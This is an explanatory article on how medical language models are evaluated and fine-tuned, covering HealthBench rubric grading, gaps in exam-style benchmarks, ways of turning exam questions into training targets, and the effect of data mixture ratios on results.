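HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests free-text answers to health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, and the model being tested writes one reply to each. According to *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, the benchmark assesses accuracy, completeness, communication quality, awareness of context and adherence to instructions.

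HealthBench grades replies with rubrics because there is no answer key. Physicians write criteria for each conversation, each of which adds or subtracts points. A language model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

Suppose someone writes that they have a sudden headache, the worst of their life. The rubric might give 10 points for telling them to get emergency care, 5 for explaining that it could be a bleed around the brain, and 3 for listing other warning signs. It might subtract 8 for suggesting that they wait until morning. A reply that meets the first two criteria scores 15/18, or 83%. If it also suggests waiting until morning, it scores 7/18, or 39%.

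A reply that says only "Call an ambulance now" would score 10/18, or 56%, although it may be the best thing to tell someone in an emergency. MedHELM similarly argues that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive and cautious replies. It adds that HealthBench doesn't test the back-and-forth that a clinician would expect from an assistant, or structured tasks such as reviewing orders. Rubrics can penalize needless length, but only if their writers think to include criteria for it.

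The grading is also uncertain. For MedHELM, three language models graded free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and clinicians rated 56 of the same answers. Agreement between the models and the clinicians was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect, and agreement among the clinicians was 0.43. An automatic measure that only compares an answer's wording with a reference text agreed with the clinicians almost as well, at 0.44, so the three graders added little. *Artificial Authority* (2026), a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a study of online therapy sessions in which the best method correlated at about 0.50 with human experts. Specific criteria such as "recommends emergency care" are probably easier to grade than clarity or the quality of a therapeutic relationship.

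HealthBench scored much higher than the exam datasets in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 56 medical benchmarks. The audit's checklist, MedCheck, has 46 criteria worth up to two points each. HealthBench got 87.0% of the points, PubMedQA 57.6% and MedQA 55.4%. A language model proposed the scores, and three researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected them.

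Only one of MedCheck's 46 criteria concerns whether a benchmark predicts clinical performance, so a high score is not evidence that it does. Others concern documentation, licences and maintenance plans. The audit is more useful for finding common gaps. Of the 56 benchmarks, 49 did nothing about contamination, 50 did not test whether small changes to the input affect a model's answers, and only 21 used highly realistic scenarios.

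### What exam questions leave out

The format of exam questions leaves some clinical abilities untested. The vignette contains the patient's history, so the test-taker never has to take one. Exam writers also try to make every question answerable, so test-takers get no credit for noticing that a test result is missing.

Each exam question also covers a single moment in a patient's care. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that clinical work takes many steps. A doctor who starts a treatment sees whether it works and changes the plan if it doesn't. An exam can include a question about what to do after a treatment has failed, but the test-taker doesn't have to notice the failure or deal with the consequences of their own earlier mistake.

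Exam questions rarely cover communication. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 7,906 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the harder MedXpertQA by topic, and only 109 (1.4%) were about communication and interpersonal skills. Even in these, the test-taker has to recognise a good reply rather than write one.

A model can do poorly on these questions without much effect on its overall score because there are so few of them. Luo and colleagues tested 80 models on 100 questions from each of 11 topics. GPT-5 ranked first overall, but Claude 3 Opus, which ranked 23rd, did best on communication. That result may be partly luck, given 80 models and only 100 communication questions.

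A good doctor sometimes orders another test or refers the patient to a specialist instead of making a decision. Unless an exam offers these as answer options, a model scores higher by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know. Chen and colleagues audited 56 medical benchmarks and found that 51 did not test how a model handles uncertainty.

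## How is an exam question turned into a training example?

An exam item has a question, answer options and a key, while instruction tuning needs a request and a target response. The question and options can serve as the request almost unchanged. The developer must choose the target response, and this choice largely determines what the model learns from the item.

One MedQA training question describes a 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has felt burning when urinating for a day. She has no fever, and tapping over her kidneys doesn't hurt. The question asks for the best treatment, which is the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. Suppose this is option D, and the other options are the antibiotics ampicillin, ceftriaxone and doxycycline. A model could be trained to respond with the letter alone, the letter and an explanation, or a reasoned answer from a stronger model. Developers can also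 rewrite the case as a dialogue or use it as a pattern for new questions.

### Which tokens count

A program first joins the request and the response into one text. The text usually follows the starting model's chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Some researchers add their own markers. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) puts the question between one pair of tags and the options between another, followed by the reasoning that the model should learn to produce.

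The joined text is a sequence of tokens z₁ to z_N. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, but only some of the predictions count. Let mₜ be 1 if token t counts and 0 if it doesn't, and let M be the number of tokens that count. The loss is then

L = −(1/M) Σ mₜ log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁).

Tokens in the vignette, options and instructions normally have mₜ = 0. Tokens in the response have mₜ = 1, and so does the marker that ends it, which teaches the model when to stop. The model isn't trained to write vignettes, but training still changes how it processes them, since every prediction in the response depends on the vignette.

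Small mistakes in this step can have large effects. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, tuned a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on medical questions with several independently written training programs and compared the results. The most damaging of the 17 faults they found was the use of a generic chat layout instead of Qwen3's own, which opens the response with an empty block for reasoning. Every training metric had looked normal despite this fault, but correcting it changed the loss on held-out examples by 0.15, about 500 times as much as correcting two arithmetic errors.

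### The letter alone

If the target response is "D", only one token contributes to the loss, apart from the end marker. A model that gives each of the four options a probability of 1/4 has a loss of −ln(1/4) ≈ 1.39 on that token, and a model that gives D a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. Training on this item can therefore reduce the loss by at most 1.39 for a model that starts with equal probabilities.

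A 300-word explanation of the same item has roughly 400 tokens, all of which count toward the loss. In Tran and Dang's main training run, the average loss per token on held-out explanations fell from 2.53 at the first check to 2.16 at the end. Over 400 tokens, this would lower the total loss from about 1,010 to 865. That reduction of nearly 150 is more than 100 times the largest reduction possible on the letter. By the same rough measure, the letter targets for all 10,178 MedQA training questions have a total loss of about 14,100, the same as about 14 long explanations.

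A model learns even less from the letter if it already gives the correct answer a high probability. If the starting model gives D a probability of 95%, the loss is only 0.05. Many current models answer most MedQA questions correctly before any medical tuning, so most of their letter targets would produce a similarly small loss.

A lower loss does not necessarily mean more medical knowledge, because much of an explanation is ordinary phrasing, and a model can reduce its loss by learning how such explanations usually sound. The answer letter is only a single token, but it is what the exam scores. Its weight in the loss depends on how the training program averages. If a batch contains one letter and one 400-token explanation, averaging over all counted tokens gives the letter 1/401 of the weight, while averaging within each example first gives it half.

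A target that contains only the letter teaches the model to connect this case with option D but doesn't explain why D is right. The model might learn that nitrofurantoin suits a bladder infection in the middle of pregnancy, or just pick up a clue in the wording of the options. Adding the option's text, as in "D: Nitrofurantoin", also connects the case with the drug.

Han, Adams and colleagues (2023) asked for answers in this form when they tested their models in *MEDALPACA*. They had tuned Meta's LLaMA models on instruction pairs made from MedQA's training questions, students' flashcards, forum answers and other sources. The tuned models typically gave an answer such as "A: Penicillin" at the first request, while the untuned ones needed several requests. On the three parts of a USMLE self-assessment, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 22% to 28%, and the fully tuned version, MedAlpaca,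 scored 47% to 60%. Because the untuned model had so much trouble with the format, these scores don't show how much medicine the tuning taught.

### The letter with the dataset's explanation

MedMCQA already includes written explanations, which can serve as longer training targets. One question asks which of four ultrasound findings is most strongly associated with an abnormal number of chromosomes in a fetus. The correct answer is cystic hygroma, a fluid-filled swelling. The explanation adds that the other three findings also raise the risk and that doctors look for two of the four in the first trimester, information that is missing if the model is trained only on the answer letter.

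Tran and Dang's 2026 corpus combines MedMCQA, MedQA and the expert-labelled part of PubMedQA. It uses explanations as training targets because, they argue, training on just "(c)" teaches a model to guess letters. This is plausible but untested, since they didn't train a model on letters for comparison or measure any model's accuracy.

It is also unclear how MedQA, which was published without explanations, was handled. Of the initial 194,000 items, 21,986 were duplicates or rejects, and these may have included the 10,178 MedQA questions.

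The order of the letter and explanation matters because a language model writes from left to right. If the target begins with "D" and then explains the choice, the model learns to choose before it explains, so the explanation can't help it choose. If the explanation comes first, the model can use it to work out the answer. After a sentence that recommends nitrofurantoin, the letter is easy to predict and adds almost nothing to the loss, so nearly all the training signal comes from the explanation.

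### A reasoned answer from a stronger model

Physicians could write better explanations than those in MedMCQA, but their time is expensive. For Med-PaLM in 2022, Singhal and colleagues asked five clinicians to write model answers and discarded the questions that the clinicians felt they couldn't answer ideally. This left 40 examples, all consumer health questions rather than exam questions.

The team used these 40 examples to train a "soft prompt", a short series of numerical vectors that goes before the ordinary written prompt, and left Flan-PaLM's 540 billion parameters unchanged. In clinicians' judgement, the share of answers that left out important information fell from 47.2% to 15.1%. The share with inappropriate or incorrect content went from 16.1% to 18.7%, a difference that could easily be chance in a test of 140 questions. The training seems to have made answers more complete without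 reducing mistakes.

Distillation provides far more examples because a stronger model, called the teacher, writes the target responses. For the pregnant woman, a teacher might write that burning without fever or kidney pain suggests a bladder infection. It could then rule out doxycycline, which can harm a fetus's teeth and bones; ceftriaxone, which requires an injection; and ampicillin, which many of the likely bacteria resist. That leaves nitrofurantoin, option D. The smaller model, called the student, trains on every step, so it can learn facts about all four drugs and learn to work through a case before answering.

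Teacher models make mistakes, so developers often use rejection sampling, which keeps only the answers that match the key. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) had a Qwen3 reasoning model try each question up to 20 times in each of three answer formats: a letter chosen from the options, a free-text answer and a list of possible answers. It then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each format. All three copies generally did better than the starting model. The copy trained on multiple-choice answers was also among the best on the other two formats, so reasoning learned from multiple-choice questions can carry over to questions without options.

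The amount of reasoning in the target seems to matter less than the token counts suggest. *ReasonMed* (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on full chains of reasoning and another on short summaries of them. The copy trained on full chains scored 69.1% overall on a group of medical question sets, and the copy trained on summaries scored 67.0%.

### Right letter, faulty reasoning

Rejection sampling checks only the final answer. Suppose the teacher writes that the pregnant woman has a kidney infection and that nitrofurantoin is the best drug for kidney infections. Both statements are wrong. She has no sign of a kidney infection, and nitrofurantoin is a poor choice for one because too little reaches the kidney tissue. The filter still keeps the response because it ends with the correct answer, "D". The student then trains on the false statements with the same weight per token as on true ones.

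This is most likely on hard questions. Let s be the share of the teacher's answers with sound reasoning, and assume that these always reach the key. Let r be the chance that faulty reasoning reaches the key anyway. Among the answers that the filter keeps, the share with faulty reasoning is

(1 − s)r / (s + (1 − s)r).

With r = 0.3, slightly better than guessing, the share is about 3% for an easy question (s = 0.9) and 55% for a hard one (s = 0.2). The student has the most to learn from the hard questions.

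Allowing more attempts per question makes the problem worse, because it keeps questions that the teacher can answer only by guessing. A teacher that guessed at random among four options would match the answer key at least once in 20 attempts on 99.7% of questions. Developers could limit this by dropping questions that the teacher rarely gets right, but they would lose many of the hard ones.

Distillation can make a student model's answers more accurate but its reasoning less factual. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning from a model in the DeepSeek-V3 family. The student's MedQA accuracy, based on a vote over 64 answers, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, and its confidence better predicted whether it was right. But the steps of its reasoning became less factual. This pattern held with different evaluators, stronger and weaker teachers,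 and other student models, and when the researchers controlled for whether the answer was correct.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to short answers that leave the reasoning largely unconstrained. Many arguments can end in "D", and a capable student can imitate the style of an expert's argument without getting each claim right. A developer looking only at the MedQA score would see a clear improvement. But the decline matters a lot if a doctor reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer, or if another developer uses it as training data.

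### The question as a dialogue

In *Dialogue is Better Than Monologue*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite about 10,200 MedQA training questions as doctor-patient conversations, to give models practice at asking for the findings. In the pregnant woman's case, the doctor asks what brings her in, how long she has had the problem and how she feels otherwise. She answers in everyday language. The doctor then examines her and recommends nitrofurantoin.

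Only the doctor's turns count towards the loss. If dₖ is the doctor's k-th turn and Hₖ is the conversation up to that point, the loss is

L = −Σₖ Σᵢ log p(dₖ,ᵢ | Hₖ, dₖ,₁, …, dₖ,ᵢ₋₁),

where i runs over the tokens of the turn. This is the same loss as before, but with several short target responses spread through the text. The model learns to ask questions, and without answer options it can't rely on elimination.

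The pregnant woman's dialogue also shows how a conversion can go wrong. The doctor's last turn includes her temperature, pulse and blood pressure, which appear nowhere earlier in the conversation. Because these numbers count towards the loss, they train the model to make up examination results. Putting them in a separate message that is excluded from the loss would avoid this. The same turn names the drug without explaining why it is better than the others, so the model learns less about treatment from this dialogue than it would from a distilled explanation.

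The doctor's questions are also limited, because Liu and colleagues told Gemini not to add any information, so the doctor can ask only about things the vignette mentions. In this example, the doctor prescribes an antibiotic without asking about allergies. Thirty-two people, including medical students, checked a sample of the dialogues and rated 79% of those made from exam questions as preserving all the essential information from the vignette. They did not rate whether a good doctor would run the consultation this way.

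Liu and colleagues compared two 3-billion-parameter models tuned on the dialogues with the same models tuned on the original multiple-choice questions. In the test, the models received a case and its answer and had to put the supporting findings in order. On the easiest level, the untuned models placed 31% of the findings correctly on average. This rose to 36% after training on dialogues and fell to 17% after training on multiple-choice questions. The fall may be due more to output format than to reasoning, since a model trained to give a final answer straight away may struggle to produce an ordered list.

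An earlier project, *Clinical Camel* (Toma, Lawler and colleagues, 2023), turned 4,000 randomly chosen MedQA training questions into explanatory dialogues. A program found relevant medical articles for each question. GPT-4 received the articles and the correct answer, and wrote a dialogue justifying that answer in detail. Its instructions encouraged it to also explain why the other options were wrong. The team combined these dialogues with about 100,000 others made from review articles and with general chatbot conversations, and trained LLaMA-2 on the responses only.

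Giving the teacher the answer keeps questions that it couldn't solve on its own. But if the answer key is wrong, the teacher will probably argue for the wrong answer, whereas rejection sampling would remove at least some of those questions. The larger Clinical Camel model scored 60.7% on MedQA, compared with 53.6% for GPT-3.5. Toma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare dialogues with other ways of preparing the data, so the score doesn't show whether the dialogue format helped.

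### New questions from old ones: the MeditronFO corpus

Exam questions can also serve as patterns for new ones. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues produced more than a third of their MeditronFO corpus this way, and they describe the whole process in unusual detail. One model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote both the new questions and the answers to all of them, in six steps:

1. The team collected 216,285 public questions. These came from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, AfriMed-QA and two sets of consumer health questions.
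2. To produce a new question, a program drew five from this pool at random, either all multiple-choice or all open-ended. The model received them as examples of format and difficulty, with instructions not to copy them, and wrote one new question with an answer. Repeating this produced 214,648 questions.
3. The model also received 14,192 clinical guidelines, one at a time. For each, it had to write ten multiple-choice cases that the guideline alone could answer, with wrong options based on common mistakes. It didn't always write exactly ten, and the total came to 145,367.
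4. For a fourth set, the five examples came from cases that clinicians had written to trip up language models. This gave 24,061 new open-ended cases without an answer key.
5. The team removed questions that overlapped with benchmarks, and then malformed ones, such as multiple-choice questions without options.
6. The model answered the remaining questions. If a question had a key, the model made up to eight attempts, and the team dropped the question if none of them matched. Answers to open-ended questions went in unchecked.

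| Part of the corpus | Before filtering | Overlap with benchmarks | Malformed | No match in eight attempts | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 216,285 | −4,113 | −214 | −16,420 | 195,538 |
| New questions modelled on them | 214,648 | −59 | −16,131 | −13,918 | 184,540 |
| Questions from guidelines | 145,367 | −7 | −3,947 | −11,646 | 129,767 |
| New clinical cases | 24,061 | −18 | – | – | 24,043 |
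| Total | 600,361 | −4,197 | −20,292 | −41,984 | 533,888 |

Before the main run, four clinicians reviewed sample questions and rewrote the instructions. They narrowed a rule against "outdated" treatments, since an older drug may be the right choice where resources are limited. They also asked for more detail about the patient's circumstances and the course of the illness, and removed phrasing that assumed a US setting. Given five examples that include the question about the pregnant woman, the model might now write one about a woman who develops a fever and back pain two days after arriving in another country. Such questions expose a student model to a wider range of patients than MedQA does, though still in exam form.

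The check in the sixth step is weaker for the new questions than for the public ones. The model wrote the answer keys to the new questions, so a match shows that its answers are consistent but not that they are correct. If the model has learned something false about a drug, it can write a question with a wrong key and then give the same wrong answer.

The answer keys for the guideline questions are better supported, because the model had the guideline when it wrote them. It apparently didn't have the guideline when it wrote the final answers. If so, the filter tends to drop questions where the guideline contradicts the answer the model would give without it, and those questions could have given a student model information its teacher lacked.

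Some examples in the final corpus seem to pair a right answer with faulty reasoning. In rough screens of samples from the corpus, two language models flagged a wrong answer key in 5% and 4% of the guideline questions, but a factual error in 14% and 13%. They flagged factual errors in 5% and 6.5% of the public questions.

The choice of teacher also affects instruction following and training length, as well as medical accuracy. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answer the questions in the corpus and trained Apertus-70B separately on each set of answers. Apertus scored 1.9 points lower on medical multiple-choice questions with Qwen's answers than with gpt-oss-120b's, but 6.8 points higher on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, such as those on length and format. Qwen's answers were also longer and required 68% more training steps, which was one reason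 the team chose gpt-oss-120b.

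## How are exam questions mixed with other data, and does the ratio matter?

Developers usually mix exam questions with other training data, such as consumer health questions, hospital records or general instructions. The mixture ratio is the share of training examples drawn from each dataset. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that leaving out one kind of data can greatly affect performance, especially on tests that resemble the missing data, but they seldom show a clear difference between moderate shares.

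### The Med-PaLM 2 mixture

The simplest way to combine datasets is to pool them and train on every example equally often. For Med-PaLM 2 in 2023, MedMCQA would then have made up nearly all of the mixture, and the 64 long answers to consumer questions only 0.03%. Singhal and colleagues set the shares themselves instead:

| Dataset | Examples | Share of mixture | Draws per example, compared with MedMCQA |
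|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 182,822 | 37.5% | 1 |
| MedQA | 10,178 | 37.5% | 18 |
| HealthSearchQA | 45 | 17.6% | about 1,900 |
| LiveQA | 10 | 3.9% | about 1,900 |
| MedicationQA | 9 | 3.5% | about 1,900 |

The last column is each share divided by the number of examples. A single LiveQA example accounts for 3.9%/10 = 0.39% of all draws, and a single MedMCQA question for 37.5%/182,822 ≈ 0.0002%, so the LiveQA example is drawn about 1,900 times as often. Examples from the three consumer sets are drawn at nearly the same rate, so the team probably gave the sets a quarter of the mixture as a group.

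With such a ratio, training either repeats the small datasets many times or leaves most of the large one unused. If training continues for one full pass through MedMCQA's 182,822 examples, each MedQA question comes up 18 times and each consumer example about 1,900 times, often enough for a model to memorise it. If training stops when each consumer example has come up 50 times, it has used only 12,800 draws in total, and over 97% of MedMCQA remains unused.

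Singhal and colleagues describe the ratios as "empirically determined" but report no results for other ratios. Their closest comparison is with the variant that had no consumer examples, which scored 86.5% on MedQA, compared with 85.4% for the main model. The difference is 14 questions out of 1,273, about the size of the sampling error, so giving a quarter of the mixture to consumer answers lowered the exam score little or not at all.

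Singhal and colleagues suggest that the main model likely scored only 75.0% on PubMedQA because the mixture contained no examples from it. But with no further training, a different prompt raised the score to 79.8% and a vote over 11 answers raised it to 81.8%, so much of the apparent effect of the mixture was due to the prompt.

### Shares of examples and shares of tokens

*Med42-v2* (Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues, 2024) pooled its datasets without reweighting them. MedMCQA made up 13.9% of the examples, MedQA 0.87% and PubMedQA 0.04%. The mix therefore had 16 MedMCQA questions for every MedQA question, while Med-PaLM 2's training sampled the two equally often. General instructions and conversations made up another 26.5%.

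The published list doesn't give enough information to rebuild this mixture. The medical datasets on it add up to 42% of the examples, but the stated medical total is 73.5%, which leaves about 405,000 examples unexplained. The version built on Llama-3.1-70B scored 80.4% on MedQA, compared with 78.6% for its starting model, but this doesn't show whether the ratio was a good one, because Christophe and colleagues tried no other mixture and added a second stage of training on preferred and rejected answers.

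A dataset's share of the examples can differ a lot from its share of the training signal, because the loss is computed per token. Two passes through the Med42-v2 data took about 1.4 billion tokens, or roughly 540 per example. MedMCQA makes up 13.9% of the examples, but only about 4% of the tokens if each question, with its options and explanation, takes 150 tokens.

The mismatch between share of examples and share of response tokens could be even larger in Med-PaLM 2's mixture. If each exam response were a single letter and each consumer answer took 200 tokens, the consumer questions would make up a quarter of the examples but supply 98.5% of the response tokens. That share would be much lower if the exam responses included long explanations.

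*InfiMed2* (2026), which describes a medical model that also reads images, reports its data mix by both examples and tokens. General instruction data makes up 16.9% of the examples but 10.8% of the tokens. Filtered answers from a teacher model make up 35.8% of the examples and 44.8% of the tokens.

### Changing the ratio at a fixed token budget

Removing a whole component from a corpus, as Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did with MeditronFO, can show whether it helps, but not how much of it a model needs. To find that out, researchers have to vary the share while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, did this with two kinds of medical data:

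- Didactic data has no patient in it. It consists of factual MedMCQA questions, two sets of consumer health questions, and textbook passages with questions derived from them.
- Patient-based data consists of MedMCQA questions that describe a patient, and tasks built from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The tasks cover diagnosis, treatment and where patients go after discharge. Each one includes only the information available at that stage of the patient's stay.

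The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five mixtures each, with the same token budget and settings. Both models started from pretrained versions without instruction tuning. The tests included exam questions and ClinicalBench, five new tasks the team built from MIMIC-III.

Each cell below gives the Qwen score first and the Llama score second, both as percentages. The medicines column gives the F1 score for the list of discharge drugs.

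| Share of patient-based data | MedQA | Hospital service | Main diagnosis | Medicines | Discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.3 / 53.3 | 59 / 77 | 76 / 55 | 16.2 / 17.9 | 26 / 31 |
| 25% | 56.3 / 55.2 | 70 / 72 | 83 / 73 | 23.0 / 19.4 | 53 / 46 |
| 50% | 57.2 / 54.1 | 73 / 78 | 82 / 60 | 28.2 / 22.6 | 53 / 52 |
| 75% | 56.5 / 53.9 | 78 / 80 | 80 / 76 | 26.9 / 19.8 | 49 / 40 |
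| 100% | 56.4 / 54.5 | 73 / 81 | 83 / 72 | 30.2 / 21.4 | 52 / 57 |
| Starting model | 50.4 / 54.0 | 34 / 68 | 72 / 56 | 19.4 / 14.3 | 15 / 16 |
| Official instruction-tuned version | – | 50 / 61 | 75 / 62 | 16.0 / 15.0 | 43 / 44 |

With Qwen, the two pure mixtures are one question apart on MedQA (56.3% and 56.4%), so a developer who looked only at that test would have no reason to prefer either. But they score 26% and 52% on predicting where patients go after discharge, and the gap is the same 26 points with Llama.

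Fan and colleagues conclude that a modest share of patient-based data brings most of the gain on records. For discharge destination, a 25% share brings all of the gain with Qwen and more than half with Llama.

The results are much weaker evidence about the best ratio. The scores for service, diagnosis and destination are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 cases per task. If so, the sampling error on the difference between two scores is about seven points. A 26-point gap is far too large to be chance, but the differences between 49% and 53% could easily be. Llama's diagnosis score goes from 55% to 73%, 60%, 76% and 72% as the patient-based share rises, and it's hard to think of a medical reason for that pattern.

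### How much of the gap is familiarity with the records?

The patient-based training data and the ClinicalBench tasks both come from MIMIC-III, and predicting the discharge destination was one of the training tasks. The comparison is therefore between models trained for this task on records from the same hospital and models trained without any patient records. The first group could have learned how the records are laid out, which answers are allowed, and how often this hospital's patients go home rather than to a nursing facility. Fan and colleagues also don't describe any step to keep the same patient from appearing in both the training and test data.

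The official instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama give a rough idea of how much this matters. Their makers trained them to follow instructions of all kinds, presumably without these record tasks. On discharge destination, Qwen scored 43% and Llama 44%, which is 17 and 13 points above their didactic-mixture versions. So a model with no special practice on the records can close half to two-thirds of the 26-point gap. The didactic models may simply have been bad at following an unfamiliar instruction.

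This leaves 9 points for Qwen and 13 for Llama. The experiment can't show whether all of that comes from familiarity with MIMIC-III or some comes from better clinical reasoning. The estimate is also rough because the official versions had far more training of other kinds.

On the medicines task, however, Qwen's official version scored 16.0, no better than the didactic mixture's 16.2, while the patient-based mixture reached 30.2. General skill at following instructions therefore doesn't explain the patient-based mixture's gain. But a model could get much of that gain by learning which drugs this hospital's intensive care patients usually go home with.

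Exam questions about patients test reasoning better when they come from a source outside the training data. On the MedQA questions written for the later steps of the US exam, which involve more patient management, Qwen scored 57.1% after didactic training and 57.6% after patient-based training. On Medbullets, it scored 46.1% and 46.8%. Each difference amounts to two or three questions. Llama scored 3.0 points higher on the MedQA questions after patient-based training than after didactic training, but 1.6 points lower on Medbullets.

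Patient-based training raised both models' scores on the MedMCQA questions that describe a patient, by 4.4 points for Qwen and 3.0 for Llama, but the training data included questions of the same kind from the same source. Most of the advantage disappears when the training and test questions come from different sources.

A hospital might still want the patient-based mixture because it benefits from a model that is familiar with its own records. The experiment is good evidence for training a model on the task it will do, but weak evidence that patient cases teach a general skill that didactic material doesn't. It also doesn't show that exam questions are bad preparation for hospital work, because both kinds of data include MedMCQA questions. Testing the same models on another hospital's records would help settle whether patient cases teach a general skill. It would also help to add a mixture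 in which the model only copies dates and names out of MIMIC-III records, since this would teach the record format without teaching medicine.

### Direction bias and synergy

Fan and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of data train reasoning in opposite directions. Didactic data goes from a concept to its attributes, such as from a disease to its symptoms. Patient-based data goes from evidence to a diagnosis. To measure this, they define a direction bias index:

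DBI = (S̄(concept → attributes) − S̄(evidence → diagnosis)) / S̄(all),

where each S̄ is an average score. After didactic training, Qwen averaged 56.6 on the concept tasks and 51.7 on the evidence tasks. With an overall average of 54.1, its DBI is 4.9/54.1 ≈ +0.09. After patient-based training, the averages were 52.4 and 57.4, for a DBI of −0.09. An equal mixture came out at −0.02.

Half of the evidence average comes from the MIMIC-III diagnosis task, so the index has the same problem as the main result. The other half comes from naming a disease from a list of symptoms, where patient-based training raised accuracy from 30.2% to 35.1% for typical symptoms and from 24.4% to 28.3% for atypical ones. The percentages fit a test of about 205 cases, which would make these gains of ten and eight cases. Both gains are in the expected direction, but they could be due to chance.

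The team also tested whether a mixture does better than its ingredients would predict. If α is the didactic share, the synergy index is

SI = Acc(mixture) − (α · Acc(didactic) + (1 − α) · Acc(patient-based)).

Synergy was calculated separately for four groups of exam questions, sorted by how much knowledge and reasoning each question demands. On questions with high reasoning and low knowledge demands, Qwen scored 73.01% after didactic training and 74.60% after patient-based training. Without synergy, a mixture with α = 0.25 would score 0.25 × 73.01 + 0.75 × 74.60 = 74.20%. It scored 76.19%, so its synergy is +1.99 points.

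All three scores are multiples of 1/63, so the models answered 46, 47 and 48 questions correctly out of 63. The synergy amounts to little more than one question. The largest value for any group, −3.06, amounts to five or six questions out of about 179. These differences are too small to support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that developers should match the ratio to the task, though that may be good advice.

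The clearest sign that mixing helps comes from PubMedQA. Qwen scored 64.8% and 70.4% when trained on a single type of data, and between 72.8% and 74.4% with the three blends. Llama didn't show the same gain, scoring between 74.0% and 75.2% with the blends and 74.6% with didactic data alone.

### The same facts as questions or as decisions

Training data can also differ in how a model has to use a fact. Cho, Zhang and Chunara (2026), in *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?*, turned overlapping facts about diseases and drugs into two kinds of training examples. One kind consists of direct questions about the facts, and the other describes patients with a complication that may rule out the usual treatment. In the second kind, the pregnant woman with a bladder infection might be allergic to nitrofurantoin, and the model would have to choose another drug.

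Their benchmark, ClinPivot, has 2,015 test questions of the second kind. They trained Qwen3-8B on several combinations:

| Training data | ClinPivot | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.5% | 90.1% |
| Factual questions | 61.1% | 92.1% |
| Treatment decisions | 70.9% | 95.7% |
| Both | 72.2% | 95.9% |
| Treatment decisions and general data | 70.1% | 95.2% |
| Both and general data | 71.6% | 95.7% |

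Training on factual questions raised the MedQA score without improving treatment decisions on ClinPivot, while training on treatment decisions improved both. But the same program generated ClinPivot and the decision training data, so they share a format. No disease appears in both the training and the test questions, so the model could not simply have memorised treatments. It could still have learned to avoid the drug that the case warns about without learning any more medicine.

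The MedQA gains would be stronger evidence, since those questions come from elsewhere, but the scores are surprisingly high. Jiang and colleagues measured 74.7% for Qwen3-8B before training, about 15 points below the starting score here. After decision training, the 8-billion-parameter model also slightly outscores the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 in the same study, at 95.3%. Differences in prompting or model version might explain part of this. Until someone repeats the experiment, the MedQA scores are a weak basis for choosing a mixture.

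### Adding general instructions

Many medical mixtures include non-medical data, mainly to stop the model from losing general abilities. In *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025), this data makes up 20% of the mixture. About two-thirds of it is ordinary instruction following, and the rest trains the model to call software functions and read long documents. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) studies forgetting with a medical mixture that is 50% general data.

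Adding general data seems to reduce medical accuracy only slightly. When Cho and colleagues added as many general examples as they had medical ones, the score for decision training fell by 0.8 points on ClinPivot and 0.4 on MedQA. However, they kept all the medical examples, so the model had as much medical training data as before.

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, ran the stricter test, in which general data displaces medical data. They kept the total at 10 million tokens and used PubMedQA for the medical part. To choose the ratio, they modelled the loss on medical questions as

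L = C · (N_med + k · N_gen^α)^(−β) + E,

where N_med and N_gen are the numbers of medical and general tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to small training runs. The term k · N_gen^α converts general tokens into an equivalent number of medical ones.

The method's recommended mixture was 67.7% general data, even though the only goal was to do well on PubMedQA. This mixture scored 76.8%, and medical data alone scored 76.4%, a difference of two questions on the 500-question test. The result suggests that a developer can replace two-thirds of the medical tokens with general data with little effect on the score, but it doesn't show that general data helps. PubMedQA may be an easy case for this substitution because it mostly tests reading, which models can also learn from general data.

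The recommended ratio is doubtful. When α is below 1, each additional general token is worth less than the one before. If the best mix contains both general and medical data, the last general token is worth as much as a medical one, so the earlier ones must be worth more. General data would then be better preparation for a medical test, token for token, than the test's own training data. This also seems to conflict with the team's fitting procedure, which doesn't let general tokens count for more than the same number of medical tokens.

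Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that general data can help with the target task itself. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a lower loss on the target data when the final training stage included some generic text. The benefit was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics, and 1.09 times as much for code.

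In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), though, adding general text consistently lowered scores on questions about Brazil's official clinical guidelines. The models were trained on material from those guidelines, with and without a 50% share of general English web text. The web text protected other abilities only slightly, and less so as the amount of training data grew. The problem may be the type of general data rather than the amount, since web text contains few instructions and this text was in a different language from the guidelines.

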